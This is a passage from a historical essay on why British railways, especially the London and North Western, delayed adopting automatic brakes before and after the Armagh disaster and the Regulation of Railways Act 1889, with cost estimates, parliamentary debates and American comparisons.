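Hick asked why the company should not use an invention by its own engineer, Webb, whom he considered one of the most able engineers in England. Hick was hardly a neutral judge, since he had owned at least part of the Bolton steelworks that Webb managed, and had become a director of the railway in 1871, the year it put Webb in charge of its locomotives.

The evidence on whether Webb profited from his patents is mixed. Steamindex reports that one biographer, Chacksfield, used letters between Moon and Webb to reject the claim that he did. Another writer, Griffiths, found that the company had free use of his inventions. But the same page lists his pay late in his career as £7,000 a year, including payment for patents. He may therefore have been paid something for his inventions in general, but none of this shows that he earned a royalty on the chain brake.

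Pride may have influenced Webb more than money. Dunn described him as a man who knew exactly what he wanted and generally brushed aside his subordinates' suggestions. According to Dunn, a brake manufacturer's agent once persuaded Webb to recommend a trial of his firm's brake, then mentioned that Webb would receive a commission of £20,000 if the company adopted it. Webb flew into a rage and had the agent thrown out, which ended the brake's chance of adoption. Dunn did not name the firm, but Rutherford thought that Webb might have been less hostile to the air brake if Westinghouse had not tried to offer him incentives. If the two accounts describe the same episode, the company rejected the Westinghouse brake, the winner of the Newark trials, partly because of an attempted bribe.

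### What automatic brakes would have cost

Speakers in the 1879 debate gave enough figures for a rough estimate of the cost. Colonel Makins, a director of another railway, priced an automatic brake at about £60 for an engine and £27 to £30 for any other vehicle, not including fitting. Peel had read that it cost £100 for an engine and £35 for a carriage.

Knowles's figure of 2,000 engines included those that pulled only goods trains, which would not have needed the brake. Official figures for the end of 1880 imply that the United Kingdom had about 5,000 passenger engines and 43,000 carriages, or one engine for every 8.6 carriages. At that ratio, the London and North Western's 5,000 carriages would have needed about 580 engines. The table gives the cost for both 2,000 and 580 engines. Its last row uses prices that Lord Colville gave the House of Lords in 1881.

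| Work on 5,000 carriages and their engines | With all 2,000 engines | With about 580 passenger engines |
|---|---|---|
| New automatic brake, at £60 an engine and £27 a carriage | £255,000 | £170,000 |
| New automatic brake, at £100 an engine and £35 a carriage | £375,000 | £233,000 |
| Making a simple vacuum brake automatic, at £10 an engine and £5 a carriage | £45,000 | £31,000 |

The right-hand column is more realistic. The prices also agree fairly well with another figure from the debate. Tennant, the railway director who opposed compulsion, estimated that British companies had spent more than £250,000 on continuous brakes for nearly 800 engines and over 8,000 carriages. At the lower prices in the table, brakes for 800 engines and 8,000 carriages would have cost £264,000.

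Maintenance was a further cost. Makins expected it to be £5,000 or £6,000 a year, about 7 per cent of an outlay of £75,000 to £80,000. At that rate, the London and North Western would have paid £12,000 to £16,000 a year.

The automatic vacuum brake also used extra coal and water to make the steam it needed. For most of a journey only a small ejector ran, to make up for leaks in the pipe, and it used much less steam than the large one that released the brakes. The company's chairman, who slowed his trains to save fuel, might well have cared about the extra fuel use, though none of the company's three defenders mentioned it in 1879.

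Nobody in the debate gave the figures needed to judge whether the company could easily afford the change, such as its revenue, its dividends and what it paid to injured passengers. Leeman, the chairman of the North Eastern Railway, expected safer brakes to reduce what he called the "ugly item of compensation". Baxter said people in the United States believed that continuous brakes paid for themselves within two or three years. Neither man offered accounts to support his claim.

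On these figures, the change would have cost roughly twice what the company had already spent on brakes. That was enough to make a thrifty chairman hesitate, but it seems to have been affordable for a company that had spent £100,000 on a brake the Board of Trade rejected.

### Were automatic brakes unreliable?

The directors' distrust had some basis, because automatic brakes did fail. Makins, whose own company had ordered an automatic brake, said that some failures of the Westinghouse brake might have had very serious consequences. Companies had to report brake failures to the Board of Trade, but their returns reflect how each company reported failures at least as much as how reliable its brakes were.

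In 1882 the Westinghouse company compared two railways' returns for its brake. The Midland Railway, which favoured a rival brake, had reported 115 faults on 332 vehicles, or one for every 3,747 miles run. The North Eastern, which used the Westinghouse brake almost exclusively, had reported 68 faults on 1,984 vehicles, or one for every 40,210 miles. The same brake appeared nearly eleven times as unreliable on the Midland. The most likely reasons are differences in maintenance or in how readily each railway reported small faults.

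Westinghouse also checked the returns against the inspectors' accident reports and listed collisions that the companies had left out. In one, in August 1881, an express from London parted in a tunnel near Edinburgh. Its last seven vehicles ran back about 1,000 yards on a gradient of 1 in 78 and hit a standing passenger train, injuring ten people. The express had Smith's vacuum brake, and the accident closely resembles the one at Armagh eight years later. Westinghouse was attacking a competitor, but it took the accidents on its list from official reports.

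*Railway Brakes* describes the automatic vacuum brake as far more prone to faults than the Westinghouse, and reports one fault for every 21.7 vehicles fitted with it on two English railways. However, the passage is about delays, and a brake that often delays trains may still be safe.

The chain brake worked well in ordinary use. Thames Star's *Automatic Brakes*, a September 1880 reprint of a British journal's report, credited it with about two and a half million stops on the North London Railway in half a year without a recorded failure. By 1892 the North London had changed to a vacuum brake, which it hoped would prove as reliable as the old one, according to Grace's Guide's *Clarke and Webb*. Webb and his directors therefore had a reason to think well of the chain brake. But those millions of stops were made by unbroken trains, so they didn't show how the brake would perform if a train came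 apart.

Counting faults also leaves out what each fault does. A burst hose stops a train with an automatic brake, but it disables the simple vacuum brake. The flaws in material that worried Hick could occur in any brake, including a chain brake. The main danger of an unexpected stop is that the next train may run into the halted one, and the block system that Knowles praised protects against that. The company's faith in signalling was therefore a reason to accept automatic brakes.

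Many engineers at other companies shared the London and North Western's doubts. In 1881 twelve engineers representing eleven companies, including the London and North Western, met to discuss continuous brakes. According to Hansard, Colville told the Lords that they had the impression that making the simple vacuum brake automatic spoilt it. Beckett-Denison, another railway director, had warned the Commons in 1879 that releasing a brake was a different problem from applying it.

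This makes it less likely that Moon invented the safety objection to hide a concern about money. But some of the engineers worked for companies, such as the Great Northern and the South Eastern, that had already bought non-automatic brakes and had their own investments to protect. The group also included engineers from the Midland and the Great Western, two companies that De La Warr praised in the same debate for moving towards the Board's conditions.

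### From the chain brake to the automatic vacuum brake

The company first tried to make its own brake automatic. In May 1879, a month before Hick spoke, Webb and John Park of the North London applied for a patent on changes to the chain brake. The trials that the Thames Star described took place on the North London the following year. The two engineers ran a wire rope from the engine to the brake levers in the guards' vans at both ends of the train. If the train parted, the rope would pull with a force of five hundredweight (about 250 kilograms) before coming apart at a joint. That was more than enough to throw both levers over, and a catch held them there until the guards released them.

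The newspaper called the device simple and completely successful, but the company soon abandoned the chain brake. In 1881 it told the Board of Trade that it would probably adopt some kind of continuous air brake once the large companies had agreed on a standard coupling, though it would not promise to. In July Colville told the Lords that the company had given up the chain brake and would adopt the simple vacuum brake. De La Warr said the company had been forced to admit that the chain brake was a failure.

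This decision is the hardest of the company's to explain by cost. The company was now prepared to put a new brake on its trains, and by Colville's prices automatic action would have added only about £31,000. Colville opposed compulsory automatic action, so he had no reason to understate the figure. A better explanation is the engineers' belief that automatic action spoilt the vacuum brake, and the extra steam may have been a further objection.

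The second change came before Armagh, although its exact date is uncertain. Other companies were making similar changes. According to Hansard, about half of the country's engines and carriages had brakes that met the Board's conditions by September 1886, compared with 11 per cent of carriages at the end of 1880. Webb applied for a patent on a detail of the vacuum brake in December 1886 and for another, on automatic vacuum brakes, in February 1888.

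The clearest evidence is from the company's general manager, George Findlay, who wrote in *The Working and Management of an English Railway* (1889) that the company had adopted the automatic vacuum brake and already had it on most of its rolling stock. His count of the engines built at the company's works stops at April 1888, so he was probably describing the position before the Armagh disaster.

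The London and North Western was therefore no longer resisting automatic brakes in June 1889, though it still had vehicles to convert. The company made the change before any law required it, while Moon was still chairman. If he refused automatic brakes in 1879 because he wanted to save money, the policy failed, because the company had to discard its chain brakes and then pay for automatic ones anyway. However, it could probably convert much of its simple vacuum equipment at roughly Colville's prices.

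Changing over was itself dangerous until every train had the same kind of brake, because the two vacuum brakes required opposite actions from the driver. He stopped the train by creating a vacuum with the simple brake and by destroying one with the automatic brake. In March 1890, nine months after Armagh, an accident happened at Carlisle when a driver was confused by an engine whose brake could work in either mode.

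## How did through traffic between companies affect the choice of brake?

Through traffic gave companies a reason to wait, because a continuous brake was less useful to a company whose neighbours used a different one. But several companies that exchanged carriages with the London and North Western fitted automatic brakes while it was still refusing to. The London and North Western probably delayed other companies more through its dealings with the Board of Trade than by exchanging carriages with them.

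### Why mixed trains lost their brakes

A driver can work a continuous brake only through an unbroken connection along the train. A London and North Western carriage of the 1870s had a chain underneath and no pipe. If another company's staff put it in the middle of a train with vacuum brakes, they could not connect the pipes on either side, and the driver lost the brake on every vehicle behind it. Carriages with pipes could also be incompatible. The Westinghouse brake needs compressed air in the pipe, while a vacuum brake needs the air taken out, so an engine equipped for one could not work the other.

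Adams wrote in *The Battle of the Brakes* that carriages passing onto another company's line went back to the old hand-brake system "in a condition of impaired efficiency".

Railways had two ways round the problem. They could run a plain pipe under a carriage, which let the driver work the brakes on the vehicles beyond it but left that carriage with no continuous brake of its own. Or they could give the carriage both kinds of brake, at up to twice the cost.

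In August 1877 the Board of Trade sent out a circular recommending that companies use the same brake wherever they exchanged traffic. According to Hansard, its spokesman Lord Henniker told the Lords about the circular in March 1878, and said he expected agreement to be hardest among the large companies that exchanged vehicles on the routes to the north. A month later, also according to Hansard, De La Warr said that unconnected lines could safely use different brakes. But he thought it essential that connected lines use the same one, such as the London and North Western and the Caledonian, its partner on the west coast route to Scotland.

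The North Eastern Railway had chosen the Westinghouse brake, but London and North Western carriages with the chain brake came onto its lines at Leeds and Normanton. According to Hansard, the North Eastern's chairman, George Leeman, said in June 1879 that one company could not determine which brake the others would adopt, and that the Board would not take responsibility for deciding.

Others thought the difficulty was smaller. Earl Cowper accepted in 1878 that different brakes complicated through traffic, but he did not think the problem serious enough to justify a law. In 1883 De La Warr complained that hardly any two railways had brakes that would work together. The Duke of Richmond and Gordon replied, according to Hansard, that companies had run trains over each other's lines for many years, so it could not be impossible. He was right that the trains could run, but this did not address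 De La Warr's concern about how they would stop.

Companies also limited the problem by sharing carriages. The Great Northern, North Eastern and North British railways set up a common fleet for through journeys in 1860, according to Science Museum Group's *East Coast Joint Stock Railway*. The London and North Western and the Caledonian did the same in 1862, according to the museum group's *West Coast Joint Stock Railway*. On these routes, the partners could choose brakes for the shared fleet without first changing every carriage they owned.

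### The incentive to wait

A simple example shows why a company might wait even if it believed in the brake. Suppose that fitting a carriage costs £35, the higher of the two prices per carriage that MPs quoted in 1879. The other figures here are illustrative. If the brake is worth £50 per carriage to the company when it works in every train, a company whose carriages never leave its own line gains £15 on each. If the carriages do 40 per cent of their running in a neighbour's incompatible trains, the company gets only 60 per cent of the benefit, or £30, and loses £5 on each.

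The second company will not fit the brake until its neighbour does. If the neighbour is in the same position, it will wait too, although each would gain £15 a carriage if both fitted it. The same problem can arise with any device whose value depends on other people's equipment, including safety features in AI systems that work together.

The company breaks even when 50 × (1 − *s*) = 35, where *s* is the share of running in incompatible trains. This gives *s* = 0.3. Below 30 per cent, the company fits the brake whatever its neighbour does. On these figures, fitting two brakes would never pay, since they would cost up to £70 and bring in at most £50. Double fitting makes sense only for carriages on which a brake is worth much more than average, such as those in fast long-distance trains.

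The example also shows that a company with through traffic benefits from using the same brake as its neighbours, whether or not that brake is automatic. If most of them have the simple vacuum brake, the company has a reason to choose it over a safer brake that does not work with it.

If this reasoning is right, companies with little through traffic should have been the first to settle on a brake. The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway fits this prediction. By March 1878 it had chosen the Westinghouse brake and was planning to fit it to 50 engines and 500 vehicles. Its chairman, Samuel Laing, later told shareholders that he thought the brake had paid for itself five times over. When De La Warr quoted this to the Lords in February 1887, Lord Stanley of Preston, the President of the Board of Trade, answered that Laing's railway was short. According to Hansard, he said it avoided many of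 the difficulties other lines had in making up trains with carriages of different patterns.

### Did the London and North Western hold the others back?

The company's own carriages account for only a small part of the delay. It had about 5,000 in 1879, and at the end of 1880 some 38,000 carriages in the United Kingdom did not meet the Board's conditions. Even if none of the company's carriages complied, they would have made up only about 13 per cent of that total. The company could have been responsible for much of the rest only if it discouraged other railways from fitting automatic brakes.

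The Caledonian had the most reason to wait for its partner, the London and North Western, to choose a brake. In June 1879 William Baxter complained that the Caledonian had been experimenting with brakes for eight years without any result, as one would expect of a company that was waiting. But nobody in the debate gave that as the reason, and the two companies eventually chose different brakes. The Caledonian chose the Westinghouse and the London and North Western the automatic vacuum. They dealt with the difference by fitting both brakes to the same vehicles. The Railway Engineer (1906) described new dining cars from the Wolverton works, for the service between London and Scotland, that had both.

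Other companies with heavy through traffic did not wait either. According to Hansard, De La Warr credited six companies in 1883 with largely meeting the Board's conditions: the Great Western, the Midland, the Brighton line, the North Eastern, the North British and the Great Eastern. The North Eastern and the North British carried other companies' through trains, and the North Eastern had chosen its brake knowing that chain-brake carriages would keep arriving at Leeds and Normanton.

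The east coast route shows that companies could run through trains together despite using different brakes. In 1879 the Great Northern mainly used a simple vacuum brake, while the North Eastern had adopted the Westinghouse. Leeman said his company, the North Eastern, nevertheless took the London trains on from York towards Edinburgh. Arthur Peel went further and said these trains proved that traffic could pass over several lines without difficulty. His claim was too strong, since neither man told the House which brakes the crews used north of York, but the companies had evidently found an arrangement they could accept.

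Some of the companies that were slowest to fit automatic brakes were far from the London and North Western's main routes. According to Hansard, at the end of 1880 the London and South Western had brakes that met the conditions on two engines and ten carriages, and the London, Chatham and Dover had them on six engines and 31 carriages. Their main lines ran south-west and south-east from London, so they probably had less reason than the northern companies to worry about chain-brake carriages.

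The timing also counts against the claim. Compliance with the Board's conditions rose from about 11 per cent of carriages in 1880 to about half of all engines and carriages in 1886. Yet in February 1887 De La Warr said that the London and North Western was still replacing its chain brake with another that failed the conditions. Compliance might have risen faster if the company had complied too, but its refusal did not prevent other companies from complying.

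Nor did other companies copy its brake. The Board wrote in 1877 that none appeared even to have tried the chain brake. This was a slight exaggeration, since the Great Northern had Clark's version on 15 carriages by the following March. But Leeman said in 1879 that no neighbouring company had adopted the chain brake.

The London and North Western may itself have followed its neighbours. The standard coupling it wanted in 1881 would have joined the pipes of different brakes, but it could not have made a vacuum brake respond to compressed air. In July 1881 Lord Colville reported that the company was changing to the simple vacuum brake "like the other Companies". This suggests that through traffic helped move it from one non-automatic brake to another, whatever its directors thought about safety or cost. De La Warr, however, said in 1887 that only one other line used the company's new brake,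 though he may have meant a particular make.

The talks about the coupling affected more than the carriages, because the Board postponed pressure on every company while the talks went on. This is the best evidence that the London and North Western delayed the other companies, though the Board chose to wait.

By September 1886, according to Hansard, British railways used six kinds of brake that were said to meet the Board's conditions and ten that did not. De La Warr warned that through running would become more difficult as companies fitted more carriages. If a carriage had no brake yet, a company could fit a plain pipe or a brake of its neighbour's type. If it already had a different type, the company had to write off the old equipment or have the carriage carry both. The Board's conditions did not solve this problem, because two brakes could each meet all of them and still not work together.

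### Why through traffic cannot explain the brake at Armagh

Irish rails were 5 feet 3 inches apart, while the British standard was 4 feet 8½ inches. Because of this difference and the sea crossing, no London and North Western carriage ever ran in a train of the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. The Irish company could therefore have fitted automatic brakes without affecting its traffic with England. It exchanged traffic with other Irish lines, but those lines had almost no automatic brakes that its own would have needed to work with.

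Ireland's record is evidence against the usual explanation. De La Warr reported that, at the end of 1880, ten of 61 English companies and five of eight Scottish ones had at least some brakes that fully met the conditions. None of the 21 Irish companies did. These counts give small and large companies equal weight, and some of the fifteen companies with such brakes had fitted them to only a few vehicles. Even so, the Scottish companies, which had important through traffic with England, did much better than the Irish ones, which had none.

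The London and North Western could have influenced the Armagh train only through its example or through the delay in legislation. Its example explains little about the Irish company's original choice of brake, because the Irish company was already using the simple vacuum brake in 1878, when the London and North Western still had the chain brake. It might help explain why the Irish company did not change later. An engineer from another Irish line, the Great Southern and Western, attended the 1881 engineers' meeting that objected to automatic vacuum brakes, but the London and North Western was only one of the eleven companies there.

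Delayed legislation is the more plausible link to the accident, since De La Warr's 1882 bill would have taken effect more than four years before it. But Colville of the English Great Northern led the opposition to that bill, not a London and North Western director.

### Couplers and brakes in the United States

American railroads had a similar problem on a larger scale, because they exchanged freight cars all over the country. Workers had to go between the cars to connect them with the traditional link and pin, which was dangerous. Automatic couplers, which lock when two cars bump together, removed most of that danger, but only if the two couplers matched.

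By 1888 less than a tenth of nearly a million freight cars had safety couplers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, which suggests that "everybody was waiting for everyone else to act". Many companies in the same position as the one in the example above could together cause this delay, even if no dominant company refused to act.

Several states tried to speed up the adoption of safety couplers through legislation. Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reported that New York would require an approved safety coupler on new cars, and that Massachusetts and Michigan already had similar laws. It added that car builders would gladly comply if they could find a coupler that met the railroads' practical needs. Invention & Technology judges that none of the state coupler laws of the 1880s was effective. They may still have been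 a nuisance to railroads that crossed state lines. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) argues that the railroads' association came to support a federal law in 1893 because it wanted one standard in place of many.

By then the industry had largely chosen a coupler. The Master Car Builders' Association compared many designs and in 1888 obtained a partial waiver of the patent rights over couplers of the type Eli Janney had invented. Other manufacturers could then make compatible couplers, and the type became the American standard, as Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* describes. The waiver dealt with the danger of monopoly that had worried British MPs in 1879.

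Freight brakes needed a technical advance as well. In 1886 and 1887 the association tested brakes near Burlington, Iowa, on trains of about fifty freight cars. The front brakes took hold before the rear ones, and the rear cars ran violently into those ahead. Westinghouse then redesigned his valve so that each car let air out of the pipe as its brake went on, and the brakes acted almost together along the whole train. This problem does not excuse the British companies' delay, because they were fitting much shorter passenger trains, and the Newark trials had shown in 1875 that an automatic brake worked on those.

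Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. From January 1898 it required automatic couplers on cars in interstate traffic, and enough cars with power brakes in each train for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. Its third section (U.S. Congress, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) allowed a railroad that had equipped enough of its own cars to refuse cars from connecting lines if their brakes would not work with its own.

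The American rule reduced the incentive to wait, because a railroad that did not fit compatible brakes could now lose traffic. It gave the receiving railroad a right to refuse cars without such brakes, while the liability clause in De La Warr's bill of 1882, recorded in Hansard, would have given a British company a strong reason to refuse them. The American rule may have added less than it seems, since lawyers in a later case argued that courts already allowed railroads to turn away cars with defective safety equipment.

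The U.S. Supreme Court case *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904) shows how a company could fit the required device and leave the danger in place. In August 1900, Johnson, a brakeman, had to couple an engine to a dining car in Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but of different types that would not lock together. He went between them, and the bumpers crushed his hand, which had to be amputated above the wrist. A lower court held that the railroad had complied because each vehicle had an automatic coupler. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the couplers had to be "effectively interchangeable".

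According to the judgment, the Act allowed nearly five years for the change, and the federal railroad regulator extended this by two years and then by another seven months. The final deadline was 1 August 1900, about seven and a half years after the Act and four days before Johnson's accident. The scale of the problem explains some of the delay. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress in 1892 that railroads were using 47 styles of coupler, and that coupling accounted for nearly 16 per cent of the 2,660 deaths among railroad employees in a year.

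### Two brake systems after 1889

Britain required automatic brakes without choosing between vacuum and compressed air, so companies continued to use incompatible systems after the law passed. Most used the automatic vacuum brake. The Great Eastern, the North Eastern, the Caledonian, the Brighton line and the London, Chatham and Dover used the Westinghouse compressed-air brake.

Companies kept building carriages with both brakes for through services. The West Coast dining cars that The Railway Engineer described were new 17 years after Armagh. The Great Central, formerly the Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire, also fitted some of its carriages with both brakes so that they could run on the North Eastern.

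Even companies with the same type of brake could have trouble running through trains. The Great Western used a stronger vacuum than the others, 25 inches of mercury instead of 21. When another company's engine took over one of its trains, the new engine's ejector sometimes could not fully release the brakes, and staff had to release them by hand on each vehicle.

The two systems competed as company standards until 1923, when the government merged most of the railways into four companies. All four chose the vacuum brake for most of their stock, and by the Second World War they had converted or scrapped much of the air-braked stock they had inherited. Some steam-hauled suburban trains from Liverpool Street station in London kept air brakes until 1962. By then the nationalized railway had decided to replace vacuum brakes with air brakes, and from 1967 it was building main-line carriages with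 them.

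## What did the law of 1889 require, and how fast was it obeyed?

The Act of 1889 let the Board of Trade order companies, one at a time, to fit automatic brakes on passenger trains, but it did not by itself oblige any company to do so. The Act did not cover goods trains. The Board did not issue some of its orders until 1891. In August 1893, four years after the Act, a minister reported general compliance everywhere except on the Highland Railway in the north of Scotland, which did not comply for at least another year.

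### From the accident to the Act

Sir Michael Hicks Beach conditionally promised a bill on 18 June, just after the government had ruled out new controversial business of any importance that session. According to Hansard, he hoped that a bill on brakes would not count as controversial, but three days later he said that any bill would probably go beyond brakes.

Major-General Hutchinson's report of 8 July met the minister's condition. Hutchinson wrote that, because of the minister's promise, he need say no more about automatic brakes. According to the text at Sinton Family Trees, he also asked whether Parliament should make the block system compulsory on old lines, as it had been for many years on new ones. Hansard records that the company that owned the Armagh line used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles.

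Hicks Beach introduced his first bill on 15 July, and it covered much more than brakes and signals. It would have replaced some level crossings with bridges and given the Board a say in the design of carriages. It also dealt with the couplings on goods wagons, because every year wagons crushed and killed men working between the buffers.

The bill nearly failed because of its coupling clauses. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach told the Commons on 23 July that he had met "very large and persistent opposition" to them and would strike them out. One MP objected, which was enough to postpone the debate. Two days later Francis Channing asked the government to protect the bill from individual obstructors, and the leader of the House answered that it "must take its chance". On 29 July Samuel Storey, the MP for Sunderland, objected that the bill was not worth having without the coupling clauses. Hicks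 Beach withdrew it and introduced a shorter one the next day.

Walter M'Laren, the MP for Crewe, blamed private wagon owners more than the railway companies for the loss of the clauses. In committee Channing proposed a milder version, requiring only that men be able to couple wagons without going between them. He said a pole already in use on the Midland Railway would be enough. Hansard records that Hicks Beach refused because he had pledged to keep couplings out of the new bill. It also records that Channing was still asking for safer couplings in April 1899.

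The shorter bill met little resistance and drew little interest. During the main Commons debate on 2 August, an MP suggested that fewer than the 40 members required for business were present, and a count found 40. The bill went through committee on 5 and 6 August, reached the Lords on 22 August and became law on 30 August, a month after its introduction.

### Brunner's objection

John Brunner, a chemical manufacturer and Liberal MP, spoke last on 2 August. He said it would be "a very serious thing" if the government decided the proper form of carriage, coupling or brake. He thought passengers and railwaymen would be safer in the long run if Parliament left these matters to those who understood them best, but he was happy for Parliament and the press to put pressure on railway managers. Viscount Sandon had taken a position close to this ten years earlier. According to Hansard, nobody answered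 Brunner that day.

Lord Balfour, who presented the bill in the Lords, came closest to a reply in his speech there on 22 August (recorded in Hansard). He said that the Board did not intend to prescribe any brake by name. Several brakes in regular use already met all the bill's conditions, he said, and the Board would accept any that did.

Balfour addressed Brunner's fear that officials would pick the equipment, but not his wider claim that managers should decide whether a train needed an automatic brake at all. The bill took that decision away from managers, and the record of the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, which had ignored an inspector's warning for eleven years, was a good reason to do so. Brunner had a stronger case against the abandoned coupling clauses, since even Channing thought they went too far in letting the Board enforce special systems.

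Another MP, Molloy, had the opposite worry, that the clause on brakes was too closely tied to existing types. He wanted the Board to have power to make rules for future inventions. Parliament did not give it that power, so only another Act could change the conditions.

### What the Act did

The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* allowed the Board to order a company to adopt the block system on its passenger lines, to interlock its points and signals, and to use continuous brakes on all trains carrying passengers. Each order set a time limit and could include exceptions.

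The Act's conditions for brakes closely followed the Board's circular of 1877, except in the wording of the rule on automatic action. The circular had asked for a brake that applied itself in an accident, but the railway director Tennant had pointed out that no brake could do this in every case. The Act required the brake to apply itself "in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". This covered a train coming apart or a pipe bursting, but did not require the brake to detect every kind of accident.

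The Act set no date for compliance. Earl De La Warr's bill of 1882 would have given every company three years to comply, but under the Act the Board had to consider a company's traffic and hear its objections before issuing an order. If the company then disobeyed, the Board had to apply to the Railway and Canal Commission, a tribunal for railway disputes, to enforce the order. The Act set a fine of up to forty shillings for every ticket without a printed fare, but no fine for a train without an automatic brake.

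The law also let companies pay for the work by issuing debentures, which are loans whose interest a company must pay before it pays its shareholders. The Board had to certify the amount, and the interest could not exceed 5 per cent. According to Hansard, William Murphy, a Dublin MP who said he spoke for "weak companies", proposed the clause, and Hicks Beach accepted it on 6 August.

The new lenders could rank ahead of existing ones. The Earl of Morley told the Lords that this was a very strong power and presumed that only extremely poor and small railways would use it. The clause made it hard for such companies to argue that they could not raise the money, but partly at the expense of people who had already lent to them.

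### Orders, deadlines and extensions

Companies had very different amounts of work left. In June 1889 most English rolling stock already met the Board's conditions, while the main Irish lines still had nearly all of theirs to fit. In Scotland 40 per cent of vehicles had no continuous brake, and the Highland Railway's vehicles had a continuous brake that was not automatic.

A year after the Act, the Board had issued several orders but had postponed those for many of the largest companies. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach told the Commons in August 1890 that the difficulty was mixed trains, which carried both goods and passengers. Goods wagons usually had no brake pipe, so the driver could not work the carriage brakes if wagons ran between the engine and the carriages. Hicks Beach had asked his inspectors to discuss possible exceptions with the companies' general managers. He added that most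 companies were preparing to comply without waiting for their orders.

The Festiniog Railway, a small slate-carrying line in Wales, shows how the Board handled such trains. According to Festipedia's *Day Log/1890-11-14*, the railway put six or seven goods wagons in front of four or five carriages, with 70 to 85 slate wagons behind. Colonel Rich, a Board inspector, wanted to stop this practice. He thought the company could fit brakes despite the lack of room on its small vehicles, but that the quarry wagons could not carry pipes, because rollers and loose slates would break them. The final order, dated 18 December 1890, gave the company a year to install the block system and a further year for interlocking and brakes. The estimated cost was £2,000. The deadline for brakes was therefore December 1892, three years and four months after the Act.

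The Highland Railway received its order on 16 February 1891, with two and a half years to comply. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in August 1893 that mixed trains made up nearly half the service on the Highland and other Scottish railways. The company ran its wagons next to the engine so that the crew could shunt them at stations while the carriages stood still, but the Board insisted on putting the carriages in front.

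The Highland Railway's directors objected that they would have to run fewer mixed trains and spend heavily on loop sidings as well as brakes. They also argued that nearly forty years' experience had shown automatic brakes to be unnecessary. A. J. Mundella, by then President of the Board of Trade, answered that the company had exaggerated the cost. He said that brakes were especially necessary on a line with such sharp curves and steep gradients, and that their absence had already caused several accidents there. Hansard records both sides in *Mixed Trains on the Highland Railway*.

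One of these accidents was a collision at Auchnashellach in October 1892. According to Hansard, the inspector reported that the required brakes would make another like it "well-nigh impossible". The company still had ten months left of the time the Board had allowed for compliance.

On 17 August 1893, the day after the deadline, Mundella complained that the company had done nothing despite two and a half years' notice. Hansard shows that the Board nevertheless extended the deadline to 31 December at the company's request. In August 1894 Mundella's successor, James Bryce, said that the company had still made no effort to rearrange its trains. According to Hansard, he hoped that an "important and wealthy Corporation" would obey the law without legal proceedings.

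By March 1901 the Board was satisfied that the engines and passenger vehicles of the Highland's mixed trains all had automatic brakes. It relied on the company's word, and an MP who knew the line told the Commons that his own experience was different, according to Hansard (1901).

The evidence for the London and North Western is poor. George Findlay, its general manager, wrote in 1889 that most of its stock already had the automatic vacuum brake. In an online discussion among railway modellers begun by whart57 (2018), *The Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, one contributor said that less than a third of the company's carriages had automatic brakes when the law took effect, and another believed that the company finished fitting them in about 1892. Neither gave a source, so Findlay's account is the better guide to the position in 1889, though he had reason to present his company well. The date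 of 1892 is plausible because it agrees with what Mundella said about the other large companies.

The country as a whole probably took about four years to comply. This estimate rests on Mundella's statement in August 1893 that the railways had generally complied, except for the Highland line. He gave no count of vehicles, and in the same exchange he mentioned a recent serious accident in County Antrim to a mixed train whose carriages lacked proper brakes. So four years is a fair estimate for the main companies but may be too short for rural lines with many mixed trains. The Highland took between five and eleven and a half years.

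The law seems to have sped up the work considerably. About half of British engines and carriages met the conditions in September 1886, and 60 per cent of English stock did in June 1889, a gain of about 10 percentage points in two and three-quarter years. At that pace, the remaining 40 per cent would have taken another eleven years. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure includes Scotland and Ireland, where fewer vehicles complied. England probably started above 50 per cent, so its pace was probably even slower.

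### Did accidents fall?

Rail travel became much safer between the late 1870s and 1901. *Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024) summarizes figures that J. Holt Schooling published in The Railway Magazine in 1903. From 1877 to 1881, one passenger died in an accident for every 17.9 million journeys, and from 1897 to 1901 one for every 75.6 million. Accidents injured 4,330 passengers in the first period and 2,988 in the second, although the number of journeys rose from 2.9 billion to 5.5 billion. By these totals, the risk of injury fell by 64 per cent, from one in 670,000 journeys to one in 1.8 million.

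The first period includes the collapse of the Tay Bridge in December 1879, which exaggerates the fall in deaths. The collapse killed about 75 people on a train, and no brake could have prevented it. The rates work out to about 162 deaths in the first period and 73 in the second. Excluding the Tay Bridge deaths, the risk of death fell by rather more than half.

Much of this improvement came before the Act or had other causes. By 1889 companies had fitted most English stock with brakes that met the Board's conditions, and the block system was widespread on the largest railways. After 1889 the Board ordered brakes, block working and interlocking together, so national totals cannot separate their effects.

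Accident reports give a better idea of how much each safeguard mattered. On 2 August 1889 Hicks Beach read to the Commons parts of the Board's report on the accidents of 1888, which attributed five accidents to inadequate brakes, seven to missing or faulty block working, and one to poor interlocking. Automatic action would clearly have mattered in only one of the five, where a pipe had come loose and disabled a simple vacuum brake. In another accident, an automatic brake had prevented injuries. Hicks Beach chose these passages to support his bill, and they do not show how many people each accident hurt. Still, they suggest that block signalling was at least as important as brakes in ordinary accidents, and that the power of a continuous brake often mattered more than its automatic action. Armagh was unusual because automatic action alone would have prevented it.

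### What did twelve years' delay cost?

We can make a rough estimate by supposing that Parliament had passed the same law in August 1877 and companies had taken four years to obey it.

The share of carriages without the required brakes fell from nearly all in 1877 to 89 per cent at the end of 1880, half in 1886, 40 per cent in 1889 and almost none in 1893. If the share changed steadily between those dates, the sixteen years were equivalent to about nine years with no carriage fitted. If companies had instead fitted every carriage at a steady pace between 1877 and 1881, the total would have been two years, so the delay added the equivalent of about seven years without the brakes.

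Accidents killed about 16 passengers a year and injured about 800 in the mid-1880s, judging by Schooling's totals for the periods before and after, excluding the Tay Bridge and Armagh disasters. Over seven years, that comes to about 112 deaths and 5,600 injuries.

The share of these casualties that the brakes would have prevented is the hardest figure to choose. William Baxter's 77 per cent is too high, because it includes accidents that better brakes would only have made less severe. In its report for 1888, the Board blamed 2 of 16 accidents at sidings, or about 13 per cent, on the lack of an efficient continuous brake. More than half of carriages already had good brakes by then, so the share might have been close to 30 per cent if none had had them. The table uses 10 and 30 per cent, and adds the 80 deaths and 260 injuries at Armagh.

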